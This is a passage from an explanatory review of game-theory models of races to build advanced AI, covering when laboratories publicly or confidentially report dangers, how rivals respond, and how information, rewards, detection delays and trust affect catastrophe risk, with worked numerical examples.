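| Never | 33% | 33% | 70% | +1.0 |
| 61% of the time | 18% | 28% | 60% | 0 |
| Always | 8% | 25% | 44% | −1.6 |

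*The second and third columns count only laboratories that have found a danger.*

If the rival never pursued, advanced laboratories would warn as often as others, and pursuit would be profitable. If it always pursued, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that pursuit would lose money. In equilibrium, the rival pursues just often enough to keep its belief at 60%.

To find this frequency, let b be the return to reporting, and let K_H and K_L be the losses from pursuit for advanced and other laboratories. A laboratory warns if its reporting cost is below b minus its expected loss. Let q be the chance that a laboratory with dangerous findings is advanced, and u the belief at which the rival breaks even. If the rival pursues with probability x, its belief after a warning is u when

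q(b − K_H x) / [q(b − K_H x) + (1−q)(b − K_L x)] = u

This gives x = b/b†, where

b† = K_H + (1−q)u(K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

In the example, b† is 6.6, so x is 4/6.6, or 61%. Once b reaches 6.6, the rival always pursues. If q were no higher than u, the rival would never pursue, because the bad news about danger would outweigh the hint that it was falling behind.

Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they lose more from pursuit. With a reporting cost of 3, for example, an advanced laboratory says nothing, while a less advanced one with the same evidence publishes it. A rival that sees the report therefore accepts that the danger is real but lowers its estimate of the probability that the sender is ahead from 70% to 60%.

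### Why rewarding warnings can backfire

A government might want to reward warnings so that laboratories publish more of them. If the reward raised the return from 4 to 7 and the rival didn't react, both kinds of laboratory would warn more often, and the share of warnings that came from advanced laboratories would rise to 65%. Pursuit would then be profitable for the rival, so it would pursue more often.

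In Ding's example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and pursuit by the rival raises it by 4. Warnings therefore make accidents less likely only if the rival pursues less than 75% of the time.

| Return to reporting | Dangerous findings published | Chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory | Pursuit after a warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
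|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no reward) | 4% | 60% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 13% | 60% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 21% | 60% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 38% | 61% | 100% | +0.077 |

The last column compares accident risk with the 3.6% it would be in the example if nobody could send warnings. The changes are small because most projects are not dangerous and laboratories publish only some of the dangerous findings.

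A moderate reward does the most good here. Warnings increase the risk of an accident when the return is above 4.95. Checking only that published warnings were accurate and came from the same mix of laboratories would reveal almost no difference between a return of 4 and one of 7. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with confidential records of all evaluations to see what laboratories had withheld.

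If a laboratory gets no reward for reporting and its only reason to report is to prevent an accident, it will warn others only when it expects their precautions to reduce the risk by more than pursuit increases it. Otherwise it would pay for the report and risk its lead without being any safer. In the example, the laboratory would lose 25 in an accident, so the precautions are worth 0.75 to it, while the added risk from certain pursuit would lower its expected payoff by 1. It therefore wouldn't warn if pursuit were certain.

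Good publicity or legal protection for those who report can remove this guarantee, as money does. The guarantee can also fail if a warning protects the laboratory's own customers while pursuit endangers other people, because the laboratory may not care enough about those other people.

Laboratories may also warn too rarely when they are not rewarded for it, because they ignore the benefit to everyone else. With a return of 0.75, there is a second equilibrium in which nobody warns, because each laboratory expects its rival to treat any warning as proof of a lead and to pursue for certain. Ding considers this equilibrium implausible because a laboratory with no lead would have more reason to warn than an advanced one, so the rival should not assume that an unexpected warning comes from an advanced laboratory.

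### Whether the rival can still catch up

Ding and Kocourek make opposite predictions about a rival that learns it is behind. The rival slows down in Kocourek's model but speeds up in Ding's, because Ding assumes that it can still catch up and that moving early is worth more when it is behind. If it could not catch up, the rival in Ding's model would also be discouraged, and advanced laboratories would be more eager than others to issue warnings.

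Ding gives one case of a developer responding to news of progress elsewhere. OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough. This shows that news of progress towards a goal can attract competition, but the rumours did not concern a danger.

The model has only one rival. With several, a warning might set off more than one pursuit, and each rival would also have to guess what the others would do. Ding also considers a single rival with a private cost of speeding up. A higher reward still leads to more warnings and more pursuit, but the rival's belief that the sender is advanced rises a little instead of staying fixed.

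Ding also assumes that a warning doesn't directly reveal capability, but Anthropic published benchmark results with its announcement. Suppose every warning in the example revealed whether the laboratory was advanced. At a return of 4, the rival would pursue every advanced laboratory that issued a warning and no other laboratory. Only 8% of advanced laboratories with dangerous findings would then warn, but 33% of those that weren't advanced would. Accident risk would fall by 0.048 percentage points, twice as much as before, so hiding progress doesn't always make warnings safer.

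### Reporting in confidence

A laboratory could instead report a danger to defenders without its rival finding out. O'Brien, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed institutions for such reporting, as an early warning system for advanced AI, in *Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities* (2024). Ding's model gives one reason to want such a system and some conditions for it to work.

Suppose that a confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 3. Both earn the same external reward, and the laboratory's return is 3.75 for a confidential report and 4 for a public warning. An advanced laboratory loses 3 if the rival pursues, so it prefers a confidential report if it expects the rival to pursue after more than 8% of public warnings.

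If every advanced laboratory reported in confidence, public warnings would come only from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would stop pursuing. Advanced laboratories would then prefer to warn in public again. In the equilibrium that Ding studies, the rival pursues after 8% of public warnings, and about a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so in confidence. Less advanced laboratories always report in public because they lose less from pursuit. A public warning still has a 60% chance of coming from an advanced laboratory.

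| Available channels | Dangerous findings reported | Pursuit after a public warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public only | 21% | 61% | −0.024 |
| Confidential only, with weaker protection | 31% | No public warnings | −0.125 |
| Both | 32% | 8% | −0.159 |
| Confidential only, with full protection | 33% | No public warnings | −0.200 |

Adding the confidential channel makes the reduction in risk more than six times as large as with public warnings alone. In another equilibrium, both channels exist but every laboratory reports in confidence, because the rival would treat any public warning as a sign of a lead. The reduction is then 0.125 points, about five times as large as with public warnings alone.

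In this example, confidential reporting alone beats public-only reporting as long as each confidential report provides at least about 15% of the protection of a public warning. This advantage depends on how much pursuit public warnings would cause. If the rival never reacted to them, public warnings would be better because they reach more defenders.

If both channels earn the same reward, raising it for both doesn't increase pursuit after a public warning, because the difference between their rewards stays the same. But if confidential reports earned 1 less than in the example, pursuit after public warnings would rise from 8% to 42%. An institution that wants laboratories to report confidentially therefore has to make sure they don't give up much credit or legal protection by doing so.

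Ding assumes that confidential reports never leak. If the rival instead learns of one in ten, the confidential channel becomes less attractive to advanced laboratories. Only they use it when public warnings are also available, so a leaked report reveals their lead and the rival pursues. To keep them indifferent between the two options, the rival must pursue more often after public warnings. Pursuit rises to 18%, and the reduction in accident risk shrinks from 0.159 to 0.127 points. A system like the one O'Brien and colleagues propose would have to limit leaks while telling enough defenders to be useful.

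Confidentiality matters even more if reporting is compulsory. In the example, a law that forced laboratories to publish every dangerous finding would raise accident risk by 0.2 percentage points, because after each warning the rival would be 70% sure that the sender was ahead, and the rival would always pursue. Compulsory confidential reports that gave defenders the same information would lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points.

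## AI race models in which one developer's failure harms all

In most models of races to build advanced AI, one developer's disaster harms every developer, whereas in the investment race one firm's bad project does not harm its rivals. The shared harm gives each developer a reason to be careful, but only to the extent that its own restraint makes a disaster less likely.

In the earlier race under full disclosure, two firms plan to invest once they are 70% confident. Suppose a bad project now also costs each firm 1, whoever funds it. If one firm held back, the other would still invest on the same date and do the same harm. Neither firm can gain by waiting, so they invest when they did before, and would do so even if the harm were 100. But each investment now leaves each firm 0.30 worse off on average.

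If failures are secret, a firm has some reason to wait, because its rival may have found a problem and quietly given up. Investing would then cause a disaster that would not otherwise happen. Firms therefore need to be more than 70% confident before they invest. Disclosure now matters because it assures each firm that its rival is still in the race, which removes a reason for caution.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) describe Bobtcheff and colleagues' race as an extreme case of their own model, in which both firms face identical risks and the first to move takes the whole prize. In the general version, two firms each decide whether to deploy an AI system now or test it privately for another period. Deployment shows everyone whether that system is safe. An unsafe system harms society, and the firm that deployed it bears only part of the harm.

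In this setting, firms may still rush to be first or be tempted to wait for someone else. They deploy too early when moving first brings a large advantage and their systems are likely to share the same flaws. When private tests are imprecise, a firm may instead wait to see what happens to its rival, and too few systems get tried. Choi and colleagues find that a firm deciding alone would make the socially optimal choice if its share of the harm matched its share of the benefits, but competition can still make it deploy too soon.

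In the other models below, developers receive no evidence about a shared project, so there is no winner's curse. Each developer chooses how much safety to give up for speed and knows the risk it is taking, but it may not know how capable its rivals are.

### Giving up safety to win

Most of this literature builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability drawn uniformly between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

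A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1−e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to all. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is large, the most capable team usually wins, and cutting corners has little effect on who wins.

Suppose that capabilities are public, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the next team. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than s − 0.3, which is worth about s − 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5s. These values are equal when s is 0.6, so the leader would lose the race if it chose a higher level of safety, and the chance of a disaster is 40%. With enmity of 1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.3 and the chance of a disaster would rise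 to 70%.

The winner's safety depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, it is μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability c, it is c/(1 + e(n−1)).
- If all capabilities are public and the leader is Δ ahead, it is Δ/e.

In each case, safety can't exceed 1. The first formula follows from weighing the effects of a small cut in a team's safety, s. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth es. It also makes a disaster more likely if the team was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en).

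The next table gives the chance of a disaster before anyone draws a capability.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With enmity of 0.5, a five-team race is safer than a two-team race when μ is above about 3.8.

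In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, since it rarely wins, but a team that knows nothing would often be taking a risk when it would have won anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research at the time was close to the no-information case, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

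It is less clear whether teams should also know one another's capabilities. A dangerous race requires every team to be weak when capabilities are private, but only requires the top two to be close when capabilities are public. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close, so making capabilities public eventually becomes more dangerous than keeping them private. At low values of μ and e, as in the last row of the table, making them public is safer.

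### When it helps to know how far ahead a rival is

The team with the highest score always wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states race for a powerful military technology, and if their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / [e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)]

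The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 57% of the time at m = 3, 65% at m = 6, and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Learning a rival's capability can reduce risk or increase it. If the states find that they are far apart, the laggard has little chance and the leader can afford to be careful. If they find that they are close, each cuts safety to get ahead. When capabilities are public and exactly equal, both choose a safety level of 2/(me), or 1 if that is lower. Solving the model with enmity of 0.9 gives these chances of a disaster:

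| Leader's advantage in capability | m = 3 | m = 6 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 63% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 46% | 54% |
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 4% |

Greater decisiveness (m) makes a close race far more dangerous, but it can make a very unequal one safer. The laggard in an unequal race still takes large risks, but it almost never wins when m is 20.

To find the net effect, Emery-Xu and colleagues average over all the capabilities the states might have. In their main illustration, enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1.44. Public capabilities are safer than private ones when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. The race is again safest when neither state knows any capabilities, including its own. At m = 6, the chance of a disaster is about 5% in that case and 44% when capabilities are public.

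The threshold of 6 is specific to this example. The added danger from openness can also disappear again when the race is extremely decisive. With the same enmity and μ but no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 49% chance of disaster whether capabilities are private or public. In that limit, public capabilities would still be more dangerous if μ were larger, and would be safer if μ were slightly smaller.

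Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as research matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have achieved nothing. By 1942, American and British officials had a much better idea of what a bomb would take. On this view, states should be open about their capabilities early in a technology's development and more guarded near the end. To follow this advice, they would have to recognise when the race had become decisive, but the model assumes they already know how decisive it is (m).

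Emery-Xu and colleagues also point to the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built its own missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. They argue that credible disclosure might have prevented this buildup. But the Soviet Union had exaggerated its strength, so the case shows the danger of false claims better than the danger of silence.

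The model first assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser also runs dangerous tests, both states become less careful, because each bears more of the risk the other creates and benefits less from its own precautions. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9, and overall safety is the average of the two states' levels, each chooses a safety level 45% lower than it would if only the winner's safety mattered, as long as neither was at the maximum.

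### Waiting until the technology is safer

In these models each state makes one choice and cannot delay it to learn more. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets states choose when to deploy, which makes it closer than the others to preemption with learning. Two states gain technical knowledge at random over time, and each can see how much the other has. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the highest of three knowledge levels, deployment is safe and certain to work.

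The first state to deploy successfully wins. Losing lowers a state's payoff by e, which is again its enmity and is less than 1, while a disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, and then the race goes on. A state that waits learns how to make the technology safer, but it doesn't learn from its rival's research or decision to wait.

A laggard may deploy before it knows how to do so safely. Suppose that a state deploying the best version it can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and that a laggard doing so has only a 3% chance of winning. The leader can deploy a version as powerful as the laggard's with a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Each state has a 1% chance per period of moving up a level.

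If enmity is 0.9, the laggard deploys anyway, because waiting would probably mean losing, which is almost as bad for it as a disaster. From this position, the race ends in disaster 41% of the time. If the laggard catches up, it can use the safer version too, and the chance falls to 7%. If enmity is 0.5, the laggard waits, and the chance of a disaster is about 7% whether or not it is behind.

Stafford and colleagues conclude that a close race is safer than an unequal one when the states are bitter rivals and the laggard has a realistic chance of winning with what it has. Otherwise, an unequal race is safer because the laggard holds back. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states are most reckless when they are level, because cutting safety can then change who wins. Here, catching up also teaches a state how to deploy more safely, so being level can make it more careful.

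Shared harm gives these states another reason to deploy early, because winning ends the race before the rival can cause a disaster. To test how much their results depend on this, Stafford and colleagues also consider a disaster that harms only the state that causes it. This removes the extra reason to deploy early, but their main results still hold because each state still wants to avoid losing.

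Making a technology safer can also increase the overall chance of a disaster. In another of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is behind, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk. If the most powerful version has a 22% chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait, and they deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up. The overall chance of a disaster is then about 4%. If safety research cuts the 22% to 16%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at once, and the overall chance rises to 17%. Further safety improvements would reduce the overall chance, because both states would already be deploying their most powerful versions.

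This comparison uses the least dangerous equilibrium at each level of risk. States that failed to coordinate on that equilibrium might already be deploying the powerful version, in which case the same research would help.

### Why more competitors can make each one less careful

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

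When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose AGI ends in disaster half the time, in which case every firm loses 100, and otherwise the winner gains 40. A firm that builds it expects to lose 30. But if a rival is going ahead at the same level of risk, the firm expects to lose 50 by dropping out and only 40 by competing on even terms. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this is why firms would still race, and the school's account suggests it could explain why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe while investing heavily.

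Extra resources always speed up development. When the number of firms is below the same threshold, extra resources can also make development safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Above the threshold, they make a catastrophe more likely. Limits on computing power could therefore have opposite effects on safety in concentrated and crowded markets. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can sometimes help, even though it adds a competitor.

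### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) separates the reasons for racing and quantifies them. In its model, three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but it also means living longer with dangerous systems.

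Gan asks how much the total hazard must fall before a laboratory accepts one more month of delay. The total hazard, H, is the danger added up over time, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The monthly interest rate is r, the number of laboratories is N, and the prize's share of the industry's total value is π. The parameter κ measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning the prize.

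If all laboratories move together, a month of delay costs them only r, because somebody will win the prize whatever the date. A laboratory acting alone also gives up some of its chance of winning, and counts only the 1/N of the hazard that falls on itself. It therefore accepts the delay only if the industry's total hazard falls by at least

Nr + κ(N−1)π

With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this is 8.3% a month, 33 times the rate under a common rule. Interest accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the laboratories' disregard for the hazard to others for 0.5, and competition for the prize for 7.5.

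| Who decides, and what they count | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three competing laboratories | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| The same, but each counts all the hazard it causes | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| The same as the first row, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| One common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
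| Two competing laboratories | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four competing laboratories | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The share of the added risk that the prize explains depends on whether we remove the prize before or after making laboratories count all the hazard they cause. Removing the prize first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate the race from the common rule, or 91%. If each laboratory already counted all its hazard, removing the prize would lower the chance by only the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%. The two causes reinforce each other because a laboratory that ignores most of the hazard gives more weight to every benefit of speed, including the prize.

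These figures illustrate the argument and do not measure the industry. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the prize would explain 44% of the gap on average. Gan also sets κ at whatever value makes the laboratories spend 50% of their computing power on capability, so the prize necessarily accounts for any hurry the other causes don't explain. If full-speed development took less than about 13 months, no value of κ would produce that 50%.

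Requiring more safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe much less if speed is not also limited. If every laboratory had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, laboratories would raise the share they use for capability from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if there were also a common rule on speed. As in Stafford and colleagues' model, racers offset some of the extra safety by taking more risk.

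Restraint by one laboratory is also much less effective than a common rule. If one laboratory cut its capability research to 0.06%, the other two would slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues more optimistically find that rivals should slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model with three laboratories, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory would have without it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. In the main example, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a small cut has almost no effect on rivals.

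In Gan's model, the race slows if every laboratory publishes its capability research immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, because each one's research moves them all forward together, so they choose the same pace as under a common rule. Publishing this research gives rivals the technology itself. That makes it very different from publishing failures, which leads firms in Bobtcheff and colleagues' model to invest sooner, or from revealing how capable a state is, which may show its rival that the race is close. A laboratory that published late or withheld some results would regain part of its lead and its reason to hurry. Gan's model leaves out foreign competitors, who could use published research without publishing their own.

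Laboratories in Gan's model choose a pace at the start and, unlike those in Fudenberg and Koh's AI models, cannot change it when they see a rival slow down. The common rule also serves only the laboratories' interests. A planner who gave failure more weight because it would harm everyone else would want an even slower pace, while one who counted the benefits to users might accept a faster one.

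## AI race models in which firms watch whether a rival stops

If the laboratories in Gan's model could see one another stop, each might be willing to stop too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how quickly firms would need to see a rival stop and how much they would need to trust each other. Their firms learn about each other's actions, whereas disclosure in Bobtcheff and colleagues' race concerns test results.

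Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with the quality of its own technology and fall with the quality of its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate depends only on the frontier, the capability level of the more advanced firm. It is as if disaster will strike when the frontier reaches some unknown level, and both firms know how likely each level is. Once both have stopped, there is no further risk of disaster, and each keeps earning from the technology it has built.

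### How far firms go when they see a stop at once

If a firm's rival has stopped, going further raises the firm's future profit at some percentage rate but risks losing all of it at the hazard rate. The firm should continue until the hazard rate exceeds that percentage rate.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its own capability. If capability is measured in years of work, firm 1's profit is proportional to

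e^(βx₁) × e^(γx₁) / [e^(γx₁) + e^(γx₂)]

and the hazard rate at frontier t is λ₀e^(κt). Here β is how fast capability raises the prize, and γ is how strongly the market favors the firm that is ahead. A firm with market share s can raise its profit at the rate β + γ(1−s) by advancing. Suppose β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4.

When the firms are level, each has half the market and can raise its profit at a rate of 0.8 a year. The hazard rate climbs from 0.2 to 0.8 in ln(4)/0.4 = 3.47 years, and neither firm goes past that point. Suppose both are still advancing then and firm A stops. Firm B sees this immediately and stops too, because the hazard rate will now exceed the growth of B's profit even though A has stopped competing. A can therefore end the danger by stopping. If A continued, the best outcome for it would be that B stopped, and even then continuing would not be worthwhile.

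The floor is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. It solves 0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1) = 0.2e^(0.4t), which gives 1.91 years. A firm whose rival has advanced has a smaller market share and therefore more to gain from going further, so the last firm to stop always gets at least this far. The firms can't plan to stop together before the ceiling, because each would do better to continue for a while after the other had stopped.

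If γ were 0, each firm would have half the market whatever it did, and the floor and ceiling would both be 1.01 years. Two firms that could make a binding agreement would also stop at 1.01 years when γ is 1, because one firm's gain in market share is the other's loss. The table shows why they do not stop then without an agreement, assuming the prize starts at 1 a year and the interest rate is 10%.

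| Outcome | A's profit | B's profit | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop at 1.01 | 5.27 | 5.27 | 22% |
| A stops at 1.01 and B continues to 2.34 | 1.88 | 7.05 | 54% |
| Both stop at 3.47 | 3.64 | 3.64 | 78% |

Both firms would prefer to stop at 1.01, but if A stopped there, B would carry on and take 79% of the market. B stops after seeing A stop only if the danger is so great that B no longer wants to advance alone. Both firms therefore go to the ceiling in this example. Fudenberg and Koh find that if γ is above about 1.8, one firm can prefer to stop early and let the other go further, though not as far as the ceiling.

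A more dangerous technology makes the firms stop sooner. If the hazard rate were twice as high at every level, the ceiling would fall to 1.73 years and the chance of a disaster before the firms reach it would fall to 63%. If safety research halved the hazard rate, the ceiling would rise to 5.20 years and the chance of a disaster would rise to 83%. Making a technology safer can therefore make a disaster more likely, as in Stafford and colleagues' model.

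### When news of a stop arrives late

A company might stop developing more capable AI months before its rivals are sure that it has. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that rivals learn of a stop after a random delay that averages 1/ω years, where a higher ω means more transparency.

To isolate the effect of the delay, they use an example in which the ceiling is zero, so each firm would stop immediately if it knew its rival had stopped. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α of 0.5 a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β of 0.25. The hazard rate λ is constant at 1, and the interest rate r is 0.1.

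Each firm will earn 10 years' worth of its current profit if both stop now, and can expect 1.18 years' worth if both race until a disaster occurs. A firm that stops without its rival ever finding out can expect only 0.74 years' worth, because the rival keeps eroding its profit and the danger continues. The table shows the value, in years of current profit, of stopping before or after the rival.

| Average delay | Stopping first | Stopping on learning that the rival has stopped |
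|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 1 year | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 3 months | 7.66 | 8.91 |
| 1 month | 9.06 | 9.60 |

With an average delay of more than 15 years, stopping first is worth less than racing. If each firm expects the other to continue until it hears news of a stop, neither will ever stop and disaster is certain. This equilibrium exists alongside a better one in which both stop at once. In general, the longest average delay that rules out endless racing in this example is

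(λ − α + β) / (rα)

The limit is as long as fifteen years because the technology is extremely dangerous, with a 63% chance of disaster in the first year (a hazard rate of 1). At a hazard rate of 0.6, the limit would be seven years. Firms can manage with less transparency when the danger is greater, because racing is worth less to them.

When news travels faster than this, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so the race becomes a war of attrition. The firm that stops second gains only until it learns that its rival has stopped, so for short delays the gain is roughly proportional to the delay. Each year of holding out costs both firms the equivalent of about 7.5 years of current profit, so it makes no sense to hold out for long to win a small advantage. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with fast enough detection, the expected overshoot past the ceiling shrinks roughly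 in proportion to the delay. The proof requires that a rival's further progress always hurts a firm and that the hazard rate has an upper limit. The hazard rate in the market-share example has no such limit, so the proof does not cover that example.

### When a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop

So far, we have assumed each firm knows that its rival would stop on learning that the firm itself had stopped. But a rival might not believe in the danger, or might be determined to win regardless of it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a chance that the rival is a "crazy type" that never stops, and call a firm's confidence that its rival is rational "trust". The August 2026 revision calls it "perceived rationality", which is more accurate because this confidence doesn't depend on the rival's promises or goodwill.

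If the average delay is two years and everything else is as before, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium when each firm thinks there is less than an 8.7% chance that its rival is rational. Between 8.7% and 17.4%, there is also an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately. Above 17.4%, a firm would rather stop first than race forever against a rival that will stop only if it hears the news. Two rational firms might still race to disaster while each waits for the other to stop, but this becomes unlikely as each firm's estimate of the chance that its rival is rational rises. When that estimate is 50%, the chance that they race to disaster is at most 4% in any equilibrium.

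Firms can coordinate by stopping together or by having one stop first and the other follow. Detecting a rival's stop faster hinders the first approach and helps the second. If rational firms are expected to stop together, each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped, and faster detection makes this safer and so more tempting. If one firm has to stop first, faster detection helps because a rational rival will follow sooner. The next table gives the value of each choice when a firm thinks its rival has an 8.3% chance of being rational.

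| Average delay | Stop now, as a rational rival would | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

*The second and third columns assume that a rational rival stops now. The fourth assumes that it continues until it learns of the firm's stop.*

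With a four-year delay, stopping together is an equilibrium, because waiting for proof that the rival has stopped takes too long. With a one-year delay, each firm would rather wait for that proof, so stopping together is no longer an equilibrium. Stopping first is still too risky, so both firms race until disaster. With a three-month delay, stopping first is better than racing forever, so endless racing is no longer certain. Delays between about seven months and about 2.3 years are harmful.

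At this level of trust, Fudenberg and Koh's bound still allows a 56% chance that two rational firms race to disaster if the detection delay is cut to three months, and a 30% chance if detection is immediate.

In this example, speeding up detection can rule out every outcome except racing, but only if each firm believes there is a 7% to 12% chance that its rival is rational. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the range would be 34% to 42%. Faster monitoring can therefore backfire, but these results give little idea of whether it would do so between real companies, because nobody has measured what they believe about each other.

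### Slowing down and starting again

Fudenberg and Koh make the strong assumption that stopping is permanent, which they defend in the revised paper by noting that a firm might find it too expensive to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. If firms can resume, the argument for the ceiling fails. A rival's threat to resume might keep a firm racing, or it might persuade both firms to stop much earlier.

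The danger might also continue after everyone stops, for instance if existing systems remain dangerous to use. A firm then bears much of the risk whether or not it advances, so it compares the growth of its profit with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is how fast the hazard rate rises with capability. In the market-share example, that ratio never exceeds 0.4, while evenly matched firms can raise their profit at a rate of 0.8, so there is no ceiling. In this case, a higher hazard rate prolongs the race, because firms already in great danger have little left to lose.

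Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, address both points. Each of two firms can now develop at any speed from zero to full speed and change it at any time. Safety research raises the safety threshold, the level of capability it has made safe, at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below this threshold. When the frontier is above it, the hazard rate rises or stays the same as the gap widens, and a pause does not remove the danger until the threshold catches up.

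The firms can race at full speed forever or pace themselves, which means keeping level with the safety threshold. Since the hazard rate may grow as they race, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. If both firms start level on the threshold, the values of pacing and racing per unit of current profit are

1 / [r − g(α−β)] and 1 / [r − (α−β) + effective hazard]

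One of the paper's examples is easier to follow if we treat its unit of time as 30 years. The interest rate is then 10% a year, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 6.7% a year, its rival's lowers it by 3.3%, and safety advances at half speed. Three outcomes are possible:

- **Only racing** is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is below (1−g)(α−β), or 1.7% a year. Both firms are then better off racing than pacing, so even a perfectly enforced agreement would not appeal to them.
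- **Racing and pacing** are both equilibria between 1.7% and 3.3% a year. The firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.
- **Pacing** is an equilibrium and racing is not if the effective hazard is above (1−g)α, or 3.3% a year. A firm then gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses less from slowing down if its rival slows down too. A firm that slows down alone loses the growth from its own progress, at rate (1−g)α. If its rival also slows down, the firm recovers part of that loss because the rival's progress erodes the firm's profit more slowly.

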